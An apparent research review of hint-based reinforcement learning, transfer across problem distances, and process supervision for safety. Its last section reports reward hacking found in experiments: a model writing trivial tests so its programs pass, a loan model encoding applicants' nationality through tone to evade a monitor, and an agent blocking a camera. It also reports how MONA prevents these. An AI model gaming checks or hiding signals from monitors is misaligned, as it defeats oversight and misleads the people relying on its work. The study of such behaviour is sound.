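On a broader set of 15,000 problems, SAGE beat GRPO by 2.0 points with Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 with Qwen3-4B. The restored signal is a good explanation for the Llama result, because 40.2% of the problems never produced a correct rollout during training with GRPO, and SAGE reduced this to 30.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, so newly solved problems can't account for much of its gain. Hints may also have helped on problems that this model solved rarely, which these percentages don't measure.

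### Hint reliance

A hint can produce successful rollouts that teach the model little. For the fraction problem, a reminder that the 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket leaves the model to do the algebra. A hint that states 5x = 6x − 14 does the difficult step for it. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difference with a quantity they call hint reliance. For a given solution, it is

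reliance = log π(solution | problem, hint) − log π(solution | problem)

Suppose a correct solution has a probability of 0.01 with the hint. If its probability without the hint is 0.005, the reliance is log 2, or about 0.7. If it is instead 0.00007, the reliance is about 5.

Let p_h be the model's success rate with the hint, p its success rate without it, and ρ the average reliance of the correct solutions that it writes with the hint. Xia and colleagues prove that

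p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ)

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 0.7, its success rate without the hint is at least 0.5 × exp(−0.7), or about 0.25. If ρ is 5, the bound is only about 0.003.

The proof splits the probability of a correct solution into two factors, the success rate and the share of all successes that take this particular form. Taking logs and averaging gives

ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL(correct solutions with the hint ‖ correct solutions without it)

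The KL divergence can't be negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h / p), which rearranges to the bound.

Both success rates in the bound are for the same model at the same point in training. The bound therefore doesn't show how an update changes p, or prove that training on hinted rollouts raises success without hints. Low reliance makes such a gain plausible, because training then reinforces solutions that the model could have written without the hint.

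The equation for ρ also implies that a powerful hint on a very hard problem must have high reliance. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time and a hint raises this to 50%, ρ is at least log 100, or 4.6, however well the hint teaches. Reliance can be low only if the problem is easier or the hint raises the success rate less. Penalising reliance therefore favours weaker hints as well as hints that keep the model close to its own way of solving the problem.

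### Training a model to write hints

HiLL, the method that Xia and colleagues propose, trains a second model to write the hints. When all eight rollouts for a problem fail, the hint writer reads the problem, one failed rollout and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The student then samples eight rollouts with each valid hint. The hint writer's reward is

chance of both outcomes × exp(−reliance per token / 0.3)

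The first factor is the probability that a group contains both successes and failures, calculated from the success rate of the hinted rollouts. Negative reliance counts as zero. The group for the best hint replaces the failed group in the student's update, and the hint writer is also trained on its rewards with GRPO. A hint that reveals the final answer or key calculations is invalid and is penalised.

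This reward uses reliance per token, but the bound requires the total for the whole solution. A correct 500-token solution with a total reliance of 5 has a reliance of only 0.01 per token. Putting 0.01 into the bound would give a success rate of at least 0.495 without the hint, when the bound actually guarantees only 0.003. Dividing by length avoids penalising solutions just for being long, but it also shrinks the penalty for long solutions that depend heavily on one hinted step. In this example, the second factor in the reward is 0.97 for a total reliance of 5 and 0.995 for a total of 0.7.

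Xia and colleagues trained two students on the same 15,000 mathematics problems as SAGE and tested them without hints on mathematics benchmarks and on two exams outside the training subject, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects). Scaf-GRPO is an earlier method that takes its hints from a stronger model.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other exams | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other exams |
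|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

HiLL beat GRPO by 2.7 and 3.1 points in mathematics and by 2.2 and 3.6 points on the other exams. On these tests, hints improved mathematics without weakening transfer. However, a comparison at graded distances, covered in the next section, found weaker far transfer with hint-assisted GRPO.

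However, hints didn't always help. Scaf-GRPO scored slightly lower than GRPO in mathematics with both models, and it lost 2.1 points on the other exams with Llama. Liao and colleagues, who ran this comparison, suggest that hints from the stronger model may reveal too much and leave the student little to explore.

The reliance penalty improved all four averages, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. This is better evidence for the idea than the bound, because the two versions of HiLL differ only in the hint writer's reward. The comparison with GRPO is less reliable, because Xia and colleagues took the GRPO and SAGE scores from the SAGE paper and selected HiLL's best checkpoint by benchmark accuracy. Each HiLL update also took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO update with Llama and 2.6 times as long with Qwen. All the runs lasted 500 updates, so the table doesn't show which method does best with equal training time.

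The penalty also made the hints shorter, with fewer mathematical expressions. In one problem, the student had to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With the penalty, the hint was to write the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter, and the student succeeded 13% of the time. Without the penalty, the 108-word hint set up the coordinates and equations, and the student succeeded 38% of the time.

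A second example suggests that low reliance doesn't guarantee a good hint. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint from the version with the penalty includes the phrase "a result just above 25", and the answer is 25. This nearly gives the answer away, though Xia and colleagues present it as conceptual guidance. An answer takes up only a few tokens, so revealing it may add little to the average reliance per token of a long solution.

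### When to withdraw a hint

The simplest way to withdraw help is on a fixed schedule. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents PieceHint, which uses a strong language model to divide each reference solution into steps and rate their importance. Problems that the student model seldom solves start with the most hints. After the student has trained on a problem a set number of times, PieceHint removes the least important step from the prompt, and repeats this until no hints are left. The schedule does not depend on whether the student has learned to solve the problem. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive schedule might work better but say it would need continual testing on every problem.

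Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a timetable that depends on the model's ability at the start of reinforcement learning. The prompt includes the beginning of a reference reasoning trace, and the share revealed at training iteration t is

share = initial share × exp(−γ × t × initial pass score)

where γ sets the overall speed. By the time γ × t reaches 5, a problem with an initial pass score of 0.5 has 8% of its original hint left, and one with a score of 0.1 has 61%. If the initial score is 0, the hint never shrinks, even if the model later learns to solve the problem. The hardest problems therefore keep their full hints throughout training under this formula. The report gives the schedule as one part of a much larger system, and its detailed analyses concern other design choices.

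SAGE decides whether to give a hint based on the model's current performance. Each time a problem comes up, the model first tries it without a hint. If every attempt in the group fails, SAGE tries up to three levels of hint, from weak to strong, and stops at the first level that produces a correct rollout. It withdraws the hint as soon as the model solves the problem alone in one of eight attempts. The repeated sampling slows training, and with Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO.

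*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) changes the help more gradually. The method samples K solutions without a hint, then lowers the hint level by one if at least one is correct and raises it by one if all fail. For a problem between the lowest and highest levels, the expected change is

2(1 − p)ᴷ − 1

where p is the success rate without a hint. The level tends to fall once the model has a better than even chance of at least one success. For K = 8, that requires p to be above 8.3%. If p stays at 20% or more, a problem at level three loses its hint after at most 4.5 visits on average. The method thus removes hints well before the model can solve a problem reliably.

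*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong language model as a teacher that decides when to change the help given to a student model. Every ten updates, the teacher reads some of the student's attempts, looks for recurring mistakes and revises its advice. For household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, it wrote general strategies for each type of task, such as how to find and place a second object. The student saw a strategy in at most half of its training groups, so it always had some practice without one.

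AutoScaffold both increased and reduced the help during training. In one household run, the teacher gave the student long procedures more and more often, then removed most of them, and later added specific reminders about the remaining mistakes. In mathematics, the prompts contained the beginning of a reference solution. The average share revealed rose from 28.7% to 33.7% over the first 100 updates and fell to 26.7% by the end. Although much of the help remained, the student averaged 62.4% on tests without hints, against 60.4% for a run trained without them. An earlier method that cut the share from 50% to 25% after 100 updates reached 61.1%.

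### Fixed hints compared with fading hints

Three methods have been compared with versions that gave the same kind of help throughout training. All scores come from tests without hints:

| Method and test | Help always present | Help adjusted or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, mathematics | 58.3% | 59.2% |
| PieceHint, mathematics | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| AutoScaffold, household tasks | 86.0% | 93.9% |

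PieceHint tests withdrawal most directly, because it compares two versions that began with the same method of choosing hints, and only one removed them. Withdrawal improved scores on all six mathematics benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. The content of the hints mattered more. Revealing the first half of each solution gave an average of 56.5%, only a point above the untrained model. Revealing the first quarter gave 60.4%, and revealing only the important steps gave 62.6%.

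In SAGE's constant version, every problem had a hint of medium strength, so SAGE's 0.9-point advantage may come from withdrawing hints or from giving stronger ones when the medium hint failed. Who writes the hints also seems to matter. When Liao and colleagues prepared ten hints for each problem before training, accuracy was 2.0 points lower than when the current model wrote new hints during training.

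The large gap between two versions of AutoScaffold shows the value of practice without help. The teacher wrote advice in the same way for both, but one version showed it in every training group. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that this version ended slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored 86.7%. That comparison is doubtful because their own overall score weights the six task types equally and the 86.7% figure does not. With equal weights, ordinary reinforcement learning scores 84.6%. If the always-helped version was also scored with equal weights, it did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

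A fixed set of advice did much worse, at 78.6%, but it came from another method and didn't fit this student's mistakes. A better-controlled experiment trained three copies of the student from the same checkpoint for 20 more updates, one with the revised advice, one with the old advice and one with none. The copy with revised advice scored highest at every checkpoint tested between updates 20 and 80. This supports updating the advice during training, but the test is too short to show whether old advice leads to lasting dependence.

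The speed of withdrawal also matters. *Teach to Learn* (2026) found that a schedule based on training data worked better than constant weighting or either of two preset schedules. Fast withdrawal weakened useful feedback early in training, and slow withdrawal kept the model learning too long from rewards it had earned with help.

### Signs of dependence

Permanent hints make some problems too easy to provide a training signal, which can lower a model's score even if it doesn't depend on the hints. A lower score therefore doesn't prove dependence. HiLL's measurements are a more direct test. The student's hint reliance rose steadily during training without the reliance penalty, meaning that its correct solutions became increasingly unlikely when the hint was removed, but stayed low with the penalty.

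The student improved even as it relied more on hints. Without the penalty, it beat GRPO by 1.6 to 1.8 points in mathematics and by 1.4 to 1.8 on the other exams, with no hints at test time. These gains were smaller than those with the penalty.

With Llama, SAGE used fewer and fewer hints as training went on. Liao and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to solve difficult problems by itself. But the 500 updates went through the 15,000 training problems about four times, so familiarity with particular problems could also explain part of the decline.

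A cheaper version called SAGE-LIGHT allows a comparison that bears more directly on transfer. It raises a problem's hint level when the model's success rate in the previous pass was below 35%, but its rule never lowers the level again. Gains over GRPO, in points, were:

| Model | SAGE, mathematics | SAGE, other exams | SAGE-LIGHT, mathematics | SAGE-LIGHT, other exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
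| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

SAGE-LIGHT kept part of SAGE's advantage in mathematics but almost none of it on the other exams. This is consistent with the idea that skills transfer less well when hints are never withdrawn. However, the differences are small, and SAGE also sampled many more rollouts and reacted to failures sooner. Researchers could isolate the effect of withdrawal by giving SAGE-LIGHT a rule that also lowers the hint level and comparing it with the original SAGE-LIGHT at equal training time.

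## The methods compared by distance from the training problems

The results so far come from different models, data and tests, so the training signals are hard to compare. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the same 64 programming problems with SFT, RFT, GRPO, GRPO with hints and self-distillation, and tested each version at five distances from the training problems. RFT and plain GRPO did best on the most distant problems. In both, the only outside information is whether a program passes its tests. Feedback density doesn't predict this ranking, because RFT, which has a target at every token, did better than GRPO with hints, which has a single reward per solution.

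### Five versions of one problem

In one training problem, a girl has to walk from the top left cell to the bottom right of a maze with two rows and n columns. Cells switch one at a time between solid ground and lava, and after each switch the program must print whether a path exists. The path is blocked exactly when a lava cell in the top row and one in the bottom row are in the same or neighbouring columns, so the program only needs to keep count of such pairs.

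| Level | What the model has to solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | The training problem, in Python | The maze |
| Another language | The training problem, in C++ | The maze |
| New story | The same task described differently | A trolley has to cross between two railway lines whose segments close and reopen |
| Same category | A different problem from the same family of algorithms | The smallest number of buses needed to travel between two cities |
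| Unrelated | Another problem from the same source | Whether a tree with one added edge has a path of exactly k steps between two points |

The counting trick solves the first three but not the last two. GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories, and Gemini-3-Pro then solved each one without seeing the original. Its programs had to pass the original tests, which is good evidence that the task stayed the same.

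The last two levels are more similar than their names suggest. The families are broad, such as "greedy" or "data structures", and the "unrelated" example is a graph problem like the maze. Both levels contain only competitive programming problems, so both count as unseen problems of the same kind on this report's four-part scale. Even the farthest level doesn't test transfer to another domain.

### Why the comparison matches recall

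A model that has learned more of the training problems will usually do better on variants of them. If one method solves 80% of the training problems and another solves 50%, a difference in their C++ scores may reflect only how much each has learned. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model throughout training and compared methods at points where they solved about the same share of the training problems. They call this matched memorisation, although a model can pass the tests without reproducing the training solution.

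For each level, they report the gain over the untrained model and a normalised gain, which divides by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 0.24 in C++, and SFT raised this to 0.44 at a recall of about 0.7. The gain is 0.20 out of a possible 0.76, or 26.3%. The paper gives 50.5% for GRPO, which reached 0.63.

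The average plain gain over the four transfer levels is 0.03 for SFT and 0.18 for GRPO. A second summary measure, the average normalised gain on the two near levels minus that on the two far levels, is 18.4 points for SFT and 21.9 for GRPO. GRPO has the larger gap even though it did better at every distance, so a small gap is not in itself a sign of good transfer.

### SFT and GRPO

SFT trained on reference solutions that contained step-by-step reasoning and Python code. GRPO received a reward of 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. At a recall of about 0.7, the share of attempts that succeeded was:

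| Level | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Another language | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| New story | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Same category | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

SFT's entire gain disappeared when the story changed. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort failed programs by their first mistake. On the original problems, SFT reduced the number of failures caused by a wrong choice of algorithm from 116 to 62. With new stories, SFT reduced it only from 177 to 172, while GRPO reduced it to 125. The SFT model had learned which algorithm goes with which text, but much less about recognising the underlying task.

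GRPO's lead took time to develop. At a recall of about 0.4, SFT scored 0.41 in C++ and GRPO scored 0.34. As recall rose to 0.7, SFT's C++ score increased by 0.03 and GRPO's by 0.29. A comparison at one early point in training would have ranked SFT above GRPO at this level.

GRPO gained at least as much on unrelated problems (0.12) as on problems from the same category as the training problems (0.08). If the model were reusing algorithms from particular training problems, it should have gained more within the category. Part of the gain may instead come from getting better at this type of task in general, such as by finishing within the length limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) similarly found that training on a single mathematics problem improved every category of a mathematics benchmark, and that better answer formatting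 explained much of the gain for some training problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one example is enough only when the model is already well suited to the task.

### The same density with a different author

RFT used the same loss and settings as SFT but took its solutions from the untrained model. A third version of SFT used solutions from another model, GPT-OSS-20B. At a recall of about 0.6, the results for all the main methods were:

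| Method | Updates | Another language | New story | Same category | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 900 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| SFT on GPT-OSS solutions | 400 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| RFT | 250 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Self-distillation | 60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| GRPO | 170 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
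| GRPO with pseudocode | 70 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GRPO with key idea | 60 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

RFT and SFT on reference solutions performed almost identically in C++, but RFT scored 10 points higher on problems in the same category and 9 points higher on unrelated ones. Their targets are equally dense, so density can't explain this difference.

Heavy repetition isn't the main cause of SFT's weak far transfer. SFT did need many more updates than RFT to reach the same recall. Each update covered 64 solutions, as many as there were training problems, so 900 updates amount to about 900 passes through the reference solutions. But the gap was already there after 100 updates each, when SFT scored 0.19 on both far levels, while RFT scored 0.30 in the same category and 0.35 on unrelated problems. Further training changed these scores little, even as recall rose from about 0.4 to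 0.7.

The three sources also differ in how unexpected their solutions are to the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability that the model gives to each token. Perplexity was 1.30 for the model's own solutions, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for those from GPT-OSS. Far transfer got worse as perplexity rose. Three sources are too few to establish a rule, but Hou and colleagues also found that the source of the solutions affects transfer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

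An alternative explanation is problem difficulty, because RFT can't train on problems that the model never solves. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tested this on models that process images and text. Removing only the hard examples from the SFT data raised average accuracy outside the training distribution by up to 4.48 points. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's average was 2.62 points higher than with GRPO. Difficulty explains the programming study's results less well, because the researchers used only training problems that the untrained model solved at least once in eight attempts.

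RFT, like GRPO, trains a model on its own solutions, but it didn't have all of GRPO's advantages. At a recall of about 0.7, the two were within a point of each other on both far levels, but in C++ RFT scored 0.40 and GRPO 0.63. Compile errors don't seem to explain this gap. They affected 6.8% of C++ programs with RFT and 5.5% with GRPO, and RFT did no better in C++ than SFT, which had a rate of 17.6%. GRPO also uses failed programs and keeps sampling new ones, whereas RFT trains repeatedly on a fixed set of successful programs. Self-distillation, which also trains on fresh samples, came close to GRPO on both near levels despite its much denser feedback. Fresh samples are therefore a plausible cause of the better near transfer.

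### Self-distillation and hints

The study's self-distillation method, SDFT, gives the teacher a solved example in its prompt. SDFT beat SFT by 10 points in C++ and by 9 with a new story, but it fell below the untrained model on both far levels. This loss had already appeared after 20 updates, when SDFT scored 0.12 on both levels. Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar loss on new programming problems with SDPO.

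The study also tested the untrained model with such an example in its prompt, which is essentially how the teacher works. When the example was the matching training problem and its solution, the model scored 0.57 in C++ and 0.63 with a new story, far above its usual level. On unrelated problems, where the example couldn't help, its score fell from 0.22 to 0.10, perhaps because the irrelevant solution made it reason less thoroughly. The student shows the same pattern without any example in its prompt, which suggests that it has learned the teacher's weaknesses along with its strengths.

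The two hint methods used GRPO with either pseudocode or the key algorithmic idea added to each training problem. They reached a recall of 0.6 in less than half as many updates as plain GRPO and did about as well on the near levels, but they scored 10 or 11 points lower than plain GRPO in the same category and 6 to 8 points lower on unrelated problems. Unlike SDFT, they kept most of the untrained model's ability. They scored just below the untrained model in the same category and 5 to 7 points above it on unrelated problems.

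Some of this shortfall may come from shorter training, because plain GRPO had nearly three times as many updates. After 60 updates each, plain GRPO scored 0.24 in the same category and 0.29 on unrelated problems, while the version with the key idea as a hint scored 0.22 and 0.29. The hinted version was well ahead in C++, at 0.56 against 0.34, so at equal updates the hint had produced a large near gain with almost no loss in far transfer. After 110 to 120 updates, the two methods still tied on unrelated problems, at 0.30, but plain GRPO led by 0.33 to 0.21 in the same category.

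The conditions were also unfavourable to hints, because the model could already solve every training problem occasionally. Hints weren't needed to restore the training signal, and the methods had no rule for withdrawing them. SAGE and HiLL, which gave hints only when every attempt had failed, improved on GRPO even on exams outside mathematics. *ADHint* reports that Hint-GRPO, which reveals a fixed share of the solution to the hardest problems, achieved high rewards in training but poor benchmark scores. That comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but it agrees with the other evidence that hints should adapt to the model.

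### How far the results can be trusted

With 64 problems at each level, a score near 0.3 has a standard error of up to 0.06 from the choice of problems alone. All methods were tested on the same problems, which makes the comparisons between them more precise, but the paper's tables give no error ranges. Most of the results at different recall levels come from the same training runs, and all use the same test problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent repeats would be.

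The paper includes two partial replications of the comparison between SFT and GRPO. The first used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a recall of about 0.5, GRPO led by 7 points in C++, 5 with a new story, 7 in the same category and 2 on unrelated problems. The second increased the number of training problems from 64 to 256. GRPO still led in C++ and, by a smaller margin, with new stories, but the methods performed about equally on the two far levels. SFT may have benefited from more varied problems, or the original gap on those levels may have been partly due to chance. GRPO's advantage in near transfer is therefore better supported than its advantage in far transfer. Neither replication included RFT, self-distillation or hints, so the findings on these methods rest on one 4-billion-parameter model.

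Matching the methods on recall also doesn't control for compute, and GRPO uses much more compute per update than SFT. Singh and colleagues' results on step rewards show how much a ranking can change when compute is equal.

Comparing methods at equal recall may also be misleading if transfer develops later than recall. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that performance in other domains can fall early in SFT and then recover with longer training. In its comparison of SFT and GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, SFT did better on five reasoning benchmarks, though total compute wasn't equal. In the programming study, SFT's far scores did not recover in this way between 100 and 1,900 updates, but training repeatedly on 64 solutions is a poor test of longer training on a large dataset.

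### Other graded tests

Reinforcement learning on outcomes also loses its benefits with distance if the training data are narrow enough. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 closely related problems and sorted other problems into five groups by how much their text differed from the training set. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

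| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Each group had 80 problems, so the losses in the farthest group amount to only two or three problems. The steady decline across groups is more convincing than the final drop below zero. The problem pool included healthcare questions as well as mathematics, so its farthest group may be more distant from the training data than anything in the programming study. The test shows that sparse feedback doesn't guarantee far transfer, but it didn't include a method with dense feedback, so it doesn't show whether dense feedback would have done worse.

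Two other studies of reinforcement learning test models on different kinds of new problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), the gains from GRPO training on simple versions of mathematics problems were usually smaller and less consistent on more complex versions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained on programming tasks could handle harder variants and combine skills it had learned separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively new idea.

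Text similarity and broad categories may both be poor measures of distance. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares fine-tuning on problems that share a test problem's topic with fine-tuning on problems that share its solution approach, and finds more transfer from a shared approach. This could explain why problems from the same category gained no more than unrelated ones in the programming study, since two problems labelled "greedy" may need quite different ideas. A level between "new story" and "same category", with different tasks that share a solution method, would better test whether a model has learned something reusable.

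## Step supervision as a safety method

A model trained on outcomes may learn any method that earns the reward, including methods its developers would reject if they understood them. Some researchers hope that step supervision can prevent this as well as improve accuracy. In the experiments described below, step rewards alone didn't prevent it. They did when training also stopped later rewards from influencing earlier steps, but this restriction can reduce performance.

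### The case against training on outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, made the safety argument on behalf of the research organisation Ought. They place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, people understand how the task divides into parts and supervise each part directly. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn to make decisions that later proved profitable, while a process-based one would learn to make decisions that a human supervisor, with help from AI tools, judges to be good in advance.

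Their first reason for preferring process supervision is that some tasks have no usable outcomes. Nobody can wait thirty years to score each prediction about a vaccine's long-term effects. People already trust some results because of the reasoning behind them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

The second reason is that outcome measures don't fully separate results that are good from results that only seem good. If a capable system can raise its score more easily by tampering with a sensor than by doing the task, training will eventually favour tampering. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that developers may avoid this by understanding each component's role and training the component only for that role.

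This approach requires people to divide long tasks into short ones that make sense separately, which they often can't do well. Stuhlmüller and Byun also acknowledge that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system's score on any single metric. Such training gradually changes what the components do, until nobody can interpret them separately. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones because they performed much better.

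### The claim that safety costs nothing

Lightman and colleagues applied this argument to written solutions. They call process supervision inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, and they expect it to make the reasoning easier to interpret. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels in their experiments, so they claim that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. They add that nobody knows how far this holds beyond mathematics, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* repeats this caveat.

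The claim is based on reward models that chose among solutions from a fixed generator. Later results support the claim for this use. Training on step labels also produced models that were better at judging tool use, and a process reward model (PRM) trained on mathematics was good at choosing among programs.

The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that training on step rewards has no drawbacks, because some step rewards take far more compute than plain GRPO and models can learn to exploit others.

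The safety half of the claim also has partial support. Uesato and colleagues found that process feedback reduced reasoning errors, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue found less reward hacking when a program checked every step exactly. But *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains why step rewards may not be enough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns steps that both look good and lead to a high final reward. So it can still learn a harmful strategy, and the step rewards may make that strategy harder to detect.

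### Approving an action before its consequences are known

A PRM usually grades the reasoning a model writes to reach an answer. An overseer can instead approve or reject each action before its consequences are known, as with the process-based business adviser. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* traces this second idea from Stuhlmüller and Byun's post through the writer Holden Karnofsky, and notes that it is now also called MONA.

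Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to prevent multi-step reward hacking. They define this as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

In ordinary RL, training favours the action a in state s with the highest value of

immediate reward + expected later rewards

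MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The optimisation is myopic because rewards for later actions don't affect the training of earlier ones. Any planning for the future has to come from the overseer.

In one of the test environments, a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. This score has a weight of 0.1, and the share of tests that the program passes has a weight of 1. Suppose the model can write either thorough tests, of which its program would pass 60%, or trivial ones, of which it would pass all:

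| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary RL compares the total rewards, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so the model has no incentive to make its later task easier.

Potential-based step rewards wouldn't solve this problem because they never change which policy is best. If the best policy under a flawed reward is a hack, it remains the best after the step rewards are added. MONA deliberately gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

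MONA's performance depends on the approval. If the approval equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval is a standard way to improve on that policy. Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that the resulting agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA also finds a best policy, but this offers no protection when the best policy exploits a flaw in the reward.

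The approval also mustn't depend on what actually happens after the action. This excludes step scores from sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's labels, because they make the judgement of each step depend on outcomes. Most of the literature still counts these scores as step supervision.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary RL with MONA in three environments designed to allow multi-step reward hacking. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how far into the future rewards counted towards each action.

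In the programming environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, then programs that passed them but often failed the researchers' better, withheld tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on the withheld tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method. The researchers had instructed the model to behave like a bad programmer so that RL could improve it, which makes the experiment less like ordinary training.

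The result may also depend on the model's initial habits, because the overseer gave no extra credit for thorough tests. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, reports that in early versions of this environment the model seldom tried to hack the reward, and it then learned safe behaviour under both methods. But initial habits can't explain everything, because in the third environment, described below, MONA removed reward hacking from an agent that had started with it.

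In the second environment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model wrote in its summary that her debt-to-income ratio was very low when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote instead that she had very little disposable income.

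Changing the nationality in this way greatly reduced the accuracy of the model trained with ordinary RL, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The change didn't affect the MONA model, whose score was about the highest possible without using nationality.

The monitor's penalty apparently didn't cause the hidden signals. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly, so RL reinforced a hidden way of using it.

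The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees this happen. An agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact figures from the original researchers' released data and adds a small experiment in which a trained classifier provides the approval:

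| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The last row is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring back the hacking.

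Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan environment, they let a frozen copy of the model make the decision after each rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and decisions again depended on nationality. A step reward that depends on outcomes can therefore bring back multi-step hacking even if training is short-sighted.

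### The performance cost

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less of the measured reward than one trained with ordinary RL. This can be an advantage when the measure is flawed, as in the programming environment, but with a reliable measure the agent may miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. For example, MONA would be unlikely to teach a move like one that Farquhar and colleagues cite from the Go program AlphaGo, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant.

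For this reason, they don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose reward hacking developers can usually detect and correct. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people may not understand. Their experiments don't measure how much performance MONA loses on realistic tasks with reliable outcomes, so the loss in practice remains unclear.

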